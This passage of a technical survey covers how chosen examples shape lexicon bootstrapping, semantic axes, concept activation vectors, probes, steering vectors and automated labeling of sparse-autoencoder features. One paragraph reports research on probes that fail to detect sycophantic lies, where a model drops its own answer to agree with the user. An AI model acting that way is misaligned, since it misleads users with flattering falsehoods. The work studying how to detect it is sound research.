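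With random seeds, the filter raised average precision for words 401 to 600 from 66.8% to 73.1%. McIntosh and Curran chose the threshold by experiment and tried four settings for n and m, so the best result may overstate the gain on a new task. The filter also relies on the first words being right. If a list drifts from its concept within the first 100 words, the filter will keep later words close to the wrong concept.

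### Making categories compete

Another way to limit drift is to grow several lists at once so that they compete for words. McIntosh and Curran had introduced one such method, weighted mutual exclusion bootstrapping (WMEB), a year earlier in *Weighted Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping for Domain Independent Lexicon and Template Acquisition*. If two categories select the same context in one round, WMEB permanently bars it from all categories, and it also excludes words that several categories select. It keeps every context it has accepted, so precise early contexts still count when more general ones are added. An older version had neither this memory nor weights for how strongly words and contexts are associated, and 58.6% of its first 500 words were correct. Adding the memory raised this to 76.4%, and adding the weights as well raised it to 88.2%.

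Researchers can also add stop categories, which are lists that they grow only to draw words away from the others and then discard. For a list of first names, a stop category for flowers would compete for the contexts that "Iris" and "Rose" bring in. In the biomedical experiment, the stop categories were amino acids, animals, body parts and organisms. They raised WMEB's precision over the first 400 words from 77.4% to 89.4%. The disease list, which had been drifting into body parts, went from 49 to 76 correct words among its first 100. BASILISK's precision rose only from 70.0% to 71.0%, as it enforces the boundaries between categories less strictly.

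Stop categories work only if the researcher knows where a list is likely to drift, which depends on the corpus. When McIntosh and Curran switched from abstracts to full articles, WMEB's precision for the first 100 antibodies fell from 95% to 30%. The algorithm had picked up contexts from the methods sections, which name the companies that supply the antibodies.

Strict competition also has drawbacks. With 100 seeds per category instead of five, WMEB's precision over the first 200 words fell from 89.5% to 72.2%, because more contexts matched multiple categories in the early rounds and were excluded. Mutual exclusion also assumes that each word belongs to one category, which is reasonable for most drug names but not for emotions. If a researcher grew separate lists for regret and apology, "sorry" would fit both, and the rule would remove it from both.

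### Where interpretability has such a loop

Training a probe once involves no such loop, because the examples and their labels stay the same while the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Bad examples can make the probe measure the wrong thing, but its mistakes don't become new examples. Likewise, errors in the emotion directions couldn't affect the stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories before anyone computed the directions.

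A feedback loop arises when a measure helps choose its own next examples. Suppose a researcher has a large pool of model-written stories and a first guess at a direction for regret, w. The researcher scores each story along w, weights the stories by their scores, and adds up their activations to get a new direction. If the rows of X hold the stories' activations, minus their average, each round replaces w with XᵀXw, which is the same kind of update as in bootstrapping. Repeating this moves w toward the direction in which the stories vary most, which could be their length or genre rather than regret. This result follows from the algebra, not from an experiment. Keeping the original examples in every round would limit the effect, much as SentProp does by adding score to the seeds.

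Some recent systems run a loop of this general kind when they label SAE features. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four labels for a feature from the ten passages that activate it most. For each label, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, and the system measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another text. Neuronpedia had labeled one feature as English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so SAGE narrowed the label to the ending of "can't".

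Han and colleagues had a model write new sentences from each label and measured the share that activated the feature strongly. In the deepest layer they tested in GPT-OSS-20B, that share rose from 12% with Neuronpedia's labels to 67% with SAGE's. They also had a model use the labels to predict how active each feature would be on held-out text. The correlation between predicted and actual activity improved less, for example from 0.52 to 0.68 in the same layer, and in one layer of Qwen3-4B it stayed at 0.65. Each figure comes from only ten features. Narrow labels have an advantage in the first test, because it is easier to write sentences that activate a feature when the label names one exact word. Such a label can do well on that test and still leave out part of what activates the feature.

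Any move away from a lexicon's seeds is an error because the seeds define the concept, but moving away from a feature's initial label may be a correction, since that label is only a guess. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature whose first label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology. Its system, InterpAgent, tested that label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. All the revised labels mentioned informal French, which the first label had missed, and all ranked above it. InterpAgent measures the feature's activity again in every round, whereas bootstrapping has no such check on whether a new word belongs.

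The current label determines which texts the system tests. If a feature is active on apologies and on refund policies, a system that starts with the label "apologies" may write only apologies and similar texts. It could then make the label more and more precise without discovering the refund policies. This risk of drift is inferred from how the systems work, and experiments that only compare final labels with initial ones do not measure it.

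Another feature that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando examined may show drift. Its first label was about medical research terms. One revision changed this to pharmacology and geometry terms, and the next added "Spanish morphology". Both revised labels ranked below the first. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that the feature is active on several unrelated things, but a single example isn't enough to distinguish that from drift. In either case, ranking the labels prevented the system from simply keeping the newest one.

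The overall results give little reason to think that more rounds reliably help. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of up to four revised labels ranked first for 79.2% of features, and the initial label ranked first for the rest. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first about 80% of the time, or somewhat less often if the revisions resembled one another. A revision ranked first for 83.3% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, based on only 60 features, and for 63.5% with GPT-4o mini, where the initial label ranked first more often than the label from any single round of revision. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that the loop may not improve steadily.

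A system can limit drift by keeping its best earlier label. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, which describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the model's output, and how the two are related. DAFI revises these descriptions for up to ten rounds. If a change improves one score but lowers another, it goes back to the best earlier version. Across 100 features, the score for describing what activates a feature rose from 82.1% to 91.4%. Some of this gain may be luck, because DAFI picks the best round using the same scores that the researchers report.

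DAFI also has a second loop, in which it saves successful revisions as written advice and uses them when it labels later features. After 120 features, the share of held-out features that passed all its tests rose from 58.0% to 92.0%, with most of the gain after the first 20. The advice also helped with a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the score for describing what activates a feature rose from 75.3% to 80.5%. This loop looks more like bootstrapping, since earlier output shapes later work, and bad advice could spread in the same way. For example, when texts written from a label fail to activate the feature, DAFI's instructions suggest narrowing the label to the observed words. If that habit makes labels too narrow, a higher pass rate would not necessarily reveal it, because DAFI uses the same tests to decide which revisions are successful.

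Counterexamples help most when they don't depend on the label being tested. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses similarity to find sentences that resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. Such sentences expose labels that are too broad. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines counterexamples written with a language model's help with a direct test of wording, which inserts individual tokens into text to see whether a supposed reasoning feature responds to words typical of reasoning rather than to reasoning itself.

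Agents that study image models can use failed predictions in a similar way. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) predicts a model's scores on images and runs another round of tests if the predictions fail. In one case, it had concluded that the model responded to educational settings, but the model gave its highest scores to images of people interacting directly with children.

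Researchers could measure label drift by choosing a varied set of texts before the first round, recording the feature's activity on all of them, and checking how well each round's label predicts that activity. If accuracy on these texts fell while the system's own scores kept rising, the label would be drifting. The texts would have to stay out of the revision loop, since the agent could otherwise fit its labels to them.

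## Directions built from two lists of examples

A measure built in one step can't drift from round to round, but it still depends on the examples its builder chose. The simplest such measures start from two lists, one of items that express a concept and one of items that lack it or express its opposite. The contrast between the two lists' vectors defines a direction, along which any item with the same kind of vector can be scored. A semantic axis is such a direction for word embeddings, and a difference-of-means probe is one for a language model's activations on texts.

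### One subtraction for words and texts

Both constructions average the vectors on each list and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean vectors of the positive and negative examples. For a semantic axis of regret, the positive list might hold the embeddings of "regret", "remorse" and "sorry", and the negative list might hold those of "proud", "glad" and "satisfied". A word with embedding w scores cos(w, v). For a probe, the positive list holds activations on regretful posts and the negative list holds activations on neutral ones. A new post with activations h scores h · v. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) turns scores into yes-or-no answers by setting a threshold halfway between the average scores of the two lists.

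When researchers add such a vector to a model's activations to change its output, they call it a steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an early method that subtracts the activations on one prompt from those on another, and a later one that averages such differences over many pairs of prompts. The emotion directions of Sofroniew and colleagues are also differences of means.

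The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to measure stereotypes in embeddings, uses the same subtraction. It compares a word w with two lists of attribute words, A and B:

s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over A) − (average of cos(w, b) over B)

It then adds up these scores over one list of target words, X, and subtracts the sum over another, Y:

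s(X, Y, A, B) = Σₓ s(x, A, B) − Σᵧ s(y, A, B)

If X holds arts words, Y holds science words, A holds female terms and B holds male terms, a positive total means the arts words are closer to the female terms than the science words are. To check whether the total could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the target words between X and Y many times and recompute the total each time.

When all vectors have length 1, their cosine equals their dot product, so the first formula becomes s(w, A, B) = w · (μ_A − μ_B). A word's association score is its projection onto a semantic axis that runs from B to A. The shuffling test changes only how the target words are divided, so a significant result doesn't show that another choice of words would give the same answer.

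### Concept activation vectors

Researchers also use directions of this kind to find out what a classifier's decisions depend on. Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in 2018. A typical use is to test whether stripes make an image classifier more likely to answer "zebra". Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) describe the steps in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. The researcher collects images of stripes and random images, and records the network's activations on both at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v. Some later versions use the difference of means instead, including *ConEx* (2026), which uses images of other concepts as negative examples.

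For each zebra photo x, the researcher then calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

Here h(x) holds the activations at the chosen layer, g is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and ∇g is the gradient of g. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means moving along v almost always raises the zebra score, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Unlike a semantic axis, TCAV tests how the network's output responds to a direction. But the TCAV score measures the response to stripes only if the two sets of images produced a direction for stripes.

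### How one example turns the direction

A two-dimensional case shows how much a single example can change the direction. If the positive examples are at (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) and the negative ones are at (−1, 0) and (−1, −0.2), the means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Their difference is v = (2, 0.2), which is 5.7° from horizontal. Replacing (1, 0.2) with (1, 2) moves the positive mean to (1, 1), so v becomes (2, 1.1) and the angle grows to 28.8°.

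The change can reverse a ranking even though the cosine between the old and new directions is high, at 0.92. A text at (0.5, 0) scores 1 along either direction. A text at (0, 1.5) scores 0.3 along the old direction and 1.65 along the new one, so it moves from below the first text to above it.

Replacing one of n positive examples moves their mean by the difference between the new and old vectors, divided by n. With 100 positive examples and the same starting mean, the replacement would turn the direction by half a degree. A long list therefore reduces the effect of one odd example, but not the effect of a property that most of the examples share. If nearly all the regretful posts are also longer than the neutral ones, adding more posts of the same kind won't remove length from the direction.

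### Where researchers get their seeds

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined how researchers choose such lists. They collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring social bias in text and traced where the words came from. Many of the papers used more than one source.

| Source of the seeds | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study | 7 | Unintended words get in unless someone cleans the list |
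| Earlier studies of bias | 7 | Words may differ in frequency or meaning in the new corpus |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers may rely on earlier validation instead of checking |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 | The list can reflect their own biases |
| Dictionaries and other lexical resources | 3 | Validation in one domain may not hold in another |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes can enter the list |
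| Population data, such as the US census | 2 | Official categories can be crude and specific to one country |

Some lists already included part of the association they were supposed to help measure. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a study that used it to test whether a corpus links women with housework would find a link partly because those words were on the list. A list for unpleasantness included "cancer" and "poverty", which may be more common in texts about some groups than others. Crowd workers had checked the words in Empath's ugliness category, but it still included "fat" and "wrinkled".

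### How the choice of seeds changes conclusions

Antoniak and Mimno then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on 197,000 reviews of romance novels and 136,000 reviews of history and biography, using 20 random resamples of each corpus. They measured how close each of six lists of female words from earlier papers was to an average vector for unpleasantness. The results for romance were similar across lists, but those for history and biography varied widely. Depending on the list, the difference between the genres ranged from not significant to large.

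But the lists do not all define women in the same way. One has pronouns and basic words such as "she" and "woman", another has "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman", and a third has stereotypically female occupations such as "nanny" and "librarians". Some of the variation therefore comes from measuring different constructs under one name. A scholar who borrowed a list because of its label, "female", could easily miss these differences.

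Antoniak and Mimno also tested whether it matters how researchers pair the words on two lists. A 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues pairs words such as "woman" and "man" and subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both words. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the results vary most. If all pairs differ in the same way, this first component explains much more of the variance than any other. In embeddings trained on 8,888 *New York Times* articles, it did so for the original gender pairs but not for shuffled ones. For social class, the first component explained more variance with shuffled pairs than with deliberate ones such as "richest" and "poorest". Shuffling lists of names made no significant difference.

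The difference of means avoids this problem. The average of the pairwise differences is μ₊ − μ₋ however the words are paired, so shuffling the pairs cannot change the direction.

Antoniak and Mimno also tested pairs of lists that are too much alike. They generated artificial lists by picking random nouns from embeddings trained on Wikipedia articles and adding the four nearest neighbors of each. The more similar the mean vectors of two lists were, the less variance the first component explained, with a correlation of −0.67. The difference of means has a related problem. When the two means are close, v is short, and accidental differences between the examples make up more of it.

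To measure how well a direction separates the two lists it was built from, they ranked the whole vocabulary along it and scored the gap between the lists' average ranks from 0 to 1. The lists of career and family words scored 0.933. Lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored 0.050, partly because "harris" and "robinson" were on both lists. But a random pairing of a list of crimes with a list of words such as "similarities" and "parallels" scored 1.000 after rounding. A low score is a warning sign, but a high score shows only that the lists differ in some way, which may not be a concept anyone wants to measure.

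### The 2022 reproduction

A group at the University of Amsterdam repeated the study a year later in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022). They wrote all the code themselves because Antoniak and Mimno had published their seed sets but not their programs. Most of the findings held. The six female lists again gave very different results, and shuffling usually weakened the first component.

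Similar lists tended to have low explained variance in the Wikipedia and *New York Times* embeddings, but in both sets of book reviews this link was nearly absent or slightly positive. The score based on average ranks, however, fell with similarity in all four corpora. Researchers can therefore expect similar lists to be hard to separate, but the figure of −0.67 doesn't hold for every corpus.

The *New York Times* articles came from April to June 2016, and the words nearest the male end of the gender direction also included "pitching" and "baseball" in the original study and "pitcher" and "catcher" in the reproduction. None of the ten seed pairs relates to sports. Even with clear seeds, the direction reflects whatever the corpus associates with them, so a list that worked in one corpus needs checking in the next.

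### Different examples of the same concept

Interpretability researchers have found a similar dependence on examples. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed in 2023 that concept activation vectors for the same concept can point in quite different directions when they come from different image datasets. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that probes for an object's orientation trained on two different datasets had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20, much lower than for the other visual concepts tested.

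A low cosine doesn't always mean that two probes disagree about actual texts, though. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared truth probes using a version that takes the test data into account:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The formula gives the correlation between the scores a and b assign to the test texts. In the two-dimensional example, the plain cosine was 0.92. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the texts vary only a tenth as much vertically as horizontally, the adjusted value is 0.999 and the turn hardly matters. If they vary five times as much vertically, it is 0.73. Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, while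 the plain cosine explained 56%.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They used logistic regression instead of subtracting means, so their results are about the choice of examples, not the subtraction formula. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They ranked a random honest answer above a random lie about 55% of the time. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a direction that covers sycophantic lies does exist. But someone who trained and tested a probe only on factual statements would see excellent results and not discover that it misses these lies.

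A probe can do no better than guessing, depending on where its examples come from. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) built directions from correct and incorrect programs in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used each direction to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the benchmarks BigCodeBench and HumanEval.

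| Source of the example programs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks from the same benchmark | 52 | 50 |
| MBPP+, a different set of tasks | 35 | 43 |
| Simple tasks written by a language model | 22 | 42 |

An obvious remedy, making the two lists as alike as possible in everything except the concept, can produce directions that do poorly on other comparisons. Ribeiro and colleagues inserted a single bug into each correct program, such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Difference-of-means directions built from these pairs had 83.3% accuracy on new pairs of the same kind from BigCodeBench. On the benchmark's own task, choosing among four programs, they reached only 19.6%, while directions built from correct programs and models' real failed attempts reached 56.7%.

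Part of the gap came from choosing the wrong layer. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using the benchmark instead of the altered pairs, accuracy rose to 32.9%. On HumanEval, the near-identical pairs lowered accuracy by only about five points. They conclude that recognizing a damaged copy of a program differs from judging an independent attempt. Closely matched lists help rule out unwanted differences, but they can also narrow the concept to the one kind of contrast they contain.

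### Different negative examples

The negative list influences the direction as much as the positive one, but researchers often choose it with less care. In TCAV it's usually a random sample, and Wenkmann and Garreau note that a score can be 0.7 with one sample and 0.5 with another. A score of 0.7 suggests that the concept matters to the classifier, while 0.5 suggests that it doesn't.

They proved that the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. For a difference of means with a fixed positive list, this follows from the standard formula for the variance of an average.

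The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way. It depends only on the sign of S(x) for each input, and when S(x) is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip that sign. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using many random examples in one run to get a stable vector, but averaging over several smaller runs to get a stable TCAV score. The positive list also needs a minimum size, and *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept. These recommendations don't cover where to draw the random examples from. If every sample comes from the same collection of photos, the result can be very stable and still depend on that collection.

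Changing the lists doesn't always do much damage. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 21 models to separate true statements from everything else, including false statements, claims about fictional places and claims about made-up ones. They then moved some of the fictional or made-up claims to the true list and retrained. The new probes stopped classing as true a median of less than 2% of true statements about the locations of cities, 4% of those about the uses of medicines and 8% of those about the meanings of words. These figures don't show whether the new probes also accepted more claims that aren't true.

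The main probe in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) was more elaborate than a difference of means. The paper got weaker results from a difference-of-means probe and points out that adding statements that are neither true nor false shifts the averages this probe depends on. A difference of means may be more sensitive to such changes than the main probe.

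The negative list also helps define the concept. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites, so "true minus false" and "true minus everything else" can be different directions. Likewise, a regret direction may change depending on whether the negative list expresses pride, sadness or no particular emotion. A researcher who wants to distinguish regret from sadness needs sad texts without regret on the negative list.

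### Different templates

Researchers usually place their examples in a template, such as a question followed by an answer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven templates on 36 behaviors of Llama 2 7B Chat. Some included an instruction, some five worked examples, and some already ended with the answer. Vectors built from the same 250 examples in different templates had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

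All seven templates nevertheless steered the model about equally well on average, and roughly a third of individual answers moved the wrong way. Similar average effects are therefore weak evidence that two vectors represent the same thing. Behaviors were easiest to steer when their pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before they use a vector.

Braun and colleagues also drew new random samples while keeping the template fixed. The resulting vectors varied widely with 5 to 30 examples, but with 200 to 500 their cosine similarity was above 0.99. A researcher who checked reliability only by resampling would conclude that the direction was almost perfectly stable, even though another reasonable template could produce a very different one.

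Templates can also introduce differences between the two lists. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax and answer format as well as in the target concept. In one contrast pair for formality from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the formal prompt is a request for a professional email about a company's quarter, and the informal one is a request for a text message to a friend. The resulting direction could represent formality, emails or the workplace.

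### Reporting the spread

Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers trace the origin of every seed set, publish the full list and explain how it fits their definition of the concept. They also recommend checking the frequency, part of speech, similarity and pairing of the seeds, and comparing the results with those from other lists. They could not find the complete list of seeds in one of the 18 papers they surveyed.

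For a probe, the record also has to include the template, the layer and the tokens whose activations the researcher used. Ribeiro and colleagues got 71% to 77% accuracy on BigCodeBench with one setup when they averaged over all the tokens of a program, and 48% to 54% when they used only the last token. On HumanEval, the last token did better. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend choosing the layer on separate data and reporting results for all the configurations tried.

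Alternative lists for a concept are most informative when different people build them from the same written definition without seeing each other's examples. Random halves of one list share its template and its author's habits, and two lists copied from the same earlier paper aren't independent either. Researchers should repeat the full analysis with each list, because they can't tell from the cosine between two directions whether both support the same conclusion.

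Suppose five people each build a regret direction, and a researcher uses all five to compare a forum about divorce with one about investing. Four directions show more regret in the divorce forum, while the fifth shows slightly more in the investing forum. An average would hide the disagreement. By reading the posts that the fifth direction scores differently, the researcher might find that its author included examples of regret over missed chances, which investors often write about. The researcher would then have to decide whether that kind of regret belongs to the construct, because more examples of either kind can't settle the question.

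## How language models label features and score the labels

SAEs find features without chosen examples, but labeling those features requires examples. Software selects texts for a language model to use in writing each label, then selects other texts to test the label. Selecting different texts can change the label, its score or both.

### From neurons to features

The usual procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), which labeled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. These neurons are units of the network itself rather than SAE features. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the five text excerpts that activated it most and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

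Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, got a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that most of the neurons with good labels were not very interesting. Many neurons may be polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated things, which a short label can't cover. Even a good label describes only the inputs that activate a neuron, not how the model uses the neuron. For example, a neuron that is active on periods might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

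Researchers hoped that SAE features would be easier to label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure to these features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran 10 million tokens of general text through the models and recorded where each feature was active. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% were never active on this text, so there were no examples to label them from.

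For each remaining feature, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens between markers and their activation strengths listed below. The passages for one feature included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The researchers sampled passages from the whole range of activation strengths because labels written only from the strongest examples often miss the weaker ones. Finally, a scorer model used the label to predict where the feature was active in a new set of passages.

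### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A label can be wrong because the feature is active on texts the label doesn't fit, or because it is inactive on texts the label does fit. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore treats a label as a claim that a neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also fits text where the feature is inactive, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't".

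Simulation is the method Bills and colleagues used. The scorer predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions s and the actual activations a:

r = cov(a, s) / (sd(a) · sd(s))

A score of 1 means that the predicted and actual activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Researchers often compute the score only on texts that activate the feature, or on a mixture of its strongest texts and random ones. EleutherAI notes that this favors broad labels. If a feature activates on only some uses of "stop", a scorer that predicts activity on every "stop" will still be right about all the active tokens, and a small sample may contain few of the uses where the feature is inactive.

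In detection, the scorer gives yes-or-no answers instead of numbers. It reads whole passages and decides whether each one activates the feature. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the activity range, and 100 inactive ones.

Suppose the label is "expressions of regret" and the test has five active and five inactive texts. The scorer accepts four of the active texts but rejects the fifth, a notice about refunds. It rejects four of the inactive texts but accepts the fifth, "I should have studied harder". Eight of the ten answers are correct, so the label scores 0.8. Some researchers instead report the AUC, the chance that a random active text ranks above a random inactive one, counting ties as half. With yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the share of active texts accepted and the share of inactive texts rejected, which is also 0.8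 here.

Despite this score, the feature may be active on far fewer than 80% of the texts that the label fits. If the feature is active on 100 of 10,000 texts, a scorer with the same error rates will accept 80 of those 100 but also 1,980 of the other 9,900, so only 3.9% of the texts it accepts would activate the feature. Random inactive texts also make the test easy. For example, few of them contain the word "stop", so they would seldom show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of inactive examples needs more work.

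Fuzzing applies detection to individual tokens. Software marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. In their study, people rated how well 81 labels described the active text in 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 and 0.34 for two scores that take less compute, one based on embeddings and the other on how well a label helps a model predict the text.

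Scoring labels costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labeling a million features would cost $200. At their prices, running detection on a million features with 100 passages each would cost about $5,900, and simulation at least $36,000. Using fewer test passages saves money but makes each score less precise.

### What FADE's separate scores add

A single score can't show how a label is wrong, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) measures clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness separately.

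For clarity, a language model writes new texts from the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random texts. The test of SAGE's labels on newly written sentences was of this kind. For responsiveness, a model instead rates existing texts as clearly expressing the concept, partly expressing it or not expressing it. Both scores use the same formula:

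G = |2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

Here a_c is the activation on a random text that expresses the concept, and a_n is the activation on a random text that doesn't. G is 1 if the two groups' activations never overlap and 0 if neither group tends to have higher activations.

Purity uses the same ratings as responsiveness but sorts the texts by activation, from highest to lowest. At each position j, the precision p_j is the share of texts so far that express the concept, and the recall r_j is the share of all concept texts found so far. Purity is the average precision:

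AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) · p_j

Suppose a feature labeled "regret" is most active on ten refund notices, somewhat less active on ten regretful posts, and inactive on 980 other texts. Each regretful post outranks 980 of the 990 texts without regret, so responsiveness is 0.98. But the ten refund notices, which don't express regret, rank above all the regretful posts, so purity is only 0.33. A researcher who looked only at responsiveness would not notice that the feature also responds to refund notices.

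FADE's examples include other combinations of scores. One feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled just "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that strongly activate it contain the word, but its clarity is low because new texts about belts don't activate it. Another feature activates strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words, which lowers its clarity and purity.

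The table shows how far each score tests the two parts of a label's claim.

| Score | Does the label fit when the feature is active? | Is the feature active when the label fits? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes | Weakly, because broad labels can still score well |
| Detection | Yes | Only if some inactive texts come close to fitting |
| Fuzzing | Yes, for individual tokens | Only for the tokens marked in the test |
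| Clarity | No | Yes, for texts written from the label |
| Responsiveness | Weakly, if the concept is rare | Yes |
| Purity | Yes | Partly |

Faithfulness instead measures a feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers scale the feature's activation by various factors and measure the share of the model's continuations that express the concept. If R₀ is that share with the feature set to zero and R_max is the highest share at any setting, faithfulness is (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if no setting raises the share above R₀. Labels for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B averaged only 0.17, and labels for its neurons averaged 0.01.

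The same comparison showed why features can be harder to describe than neurons even when they are more specific. Feature labels had higher purity than neuron labels (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Puri and colleagues found a group of features whose labels were close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce texts that activated the features.

They also checked whether a high simulation score could replace the other measures, using published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model that wrote these labels had learned from labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, but worse purity. Choosing labels by simulation score alone therefore did not remove those that covered only part of what activates a neuron.

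Responsiveness and purity exclude every text that a model rates as partly expressing the concept. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes labels in a structured notation, does the same. When GPT-4o rated texts for Puri and colleagues, it found 19,716 clear cases and 24,766 partial ones. Excluding the partial cases removes more than half of the texts in which the concept appears at all, and labels are most likely to fail on these partial cases. They are also hard to rate. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93.4% of the texts without the concept but on only 44.8% of the partial cases.

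### Small tests in current use

Many recent evaluations use far fewer texts than Paulo and colleagues did. *C²R* (2026), which introduces a way to train SAEs, tested 128 features from each SAE. A language model wrote each label from 15 texts, and GPT-5-mini predicted the feature's activity on 15 others. If a scorer is right 80% of the time in the long run, its accuracy on 15 texts will typically differ from that by about 10 percentage points. These errors largely cancel out in an average over 128 features, but not in a ranking of the features.

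*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses only four active and four inactive texts per feature. Its score combines the share of active texts accepted, r⁺, with the share of inactive texts rejected, r⁻:

I = 2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

If a label is so vague that the scorer accepts every text, r⁻ and the score are both 0, whereas ordinary detection would give the label 0.5. The formula penalizes lopsided labels but can't make up for the small number of texts.

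Some researchers use label scores to decide which features to keep. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a classifier that recognizes AI-written text from features with readable labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote each label, of up to 20 words, from ten documents on which the feature ranged from inactive to highly active. It then used the label to sort 50 documents by how active the feature was on each, and the score was the rank correlation between its sorting and the true activity levels. The stricter version of the classifier could use only features that scored above 0.7. If a score depends heavily on which documents the software picked, so does the set of features an auditor reads about.

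DAFI, a system by Liu and colleagues that revises labels in a loop, uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, compared with roughly 17,000 for detection with 100 passages.

A low score can also mean either that the feature has no clear pattern or that the model described the pattern badly. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the two with a test that needs no label. They studied a model that predicts protein structures. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four stretches of protein that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out.

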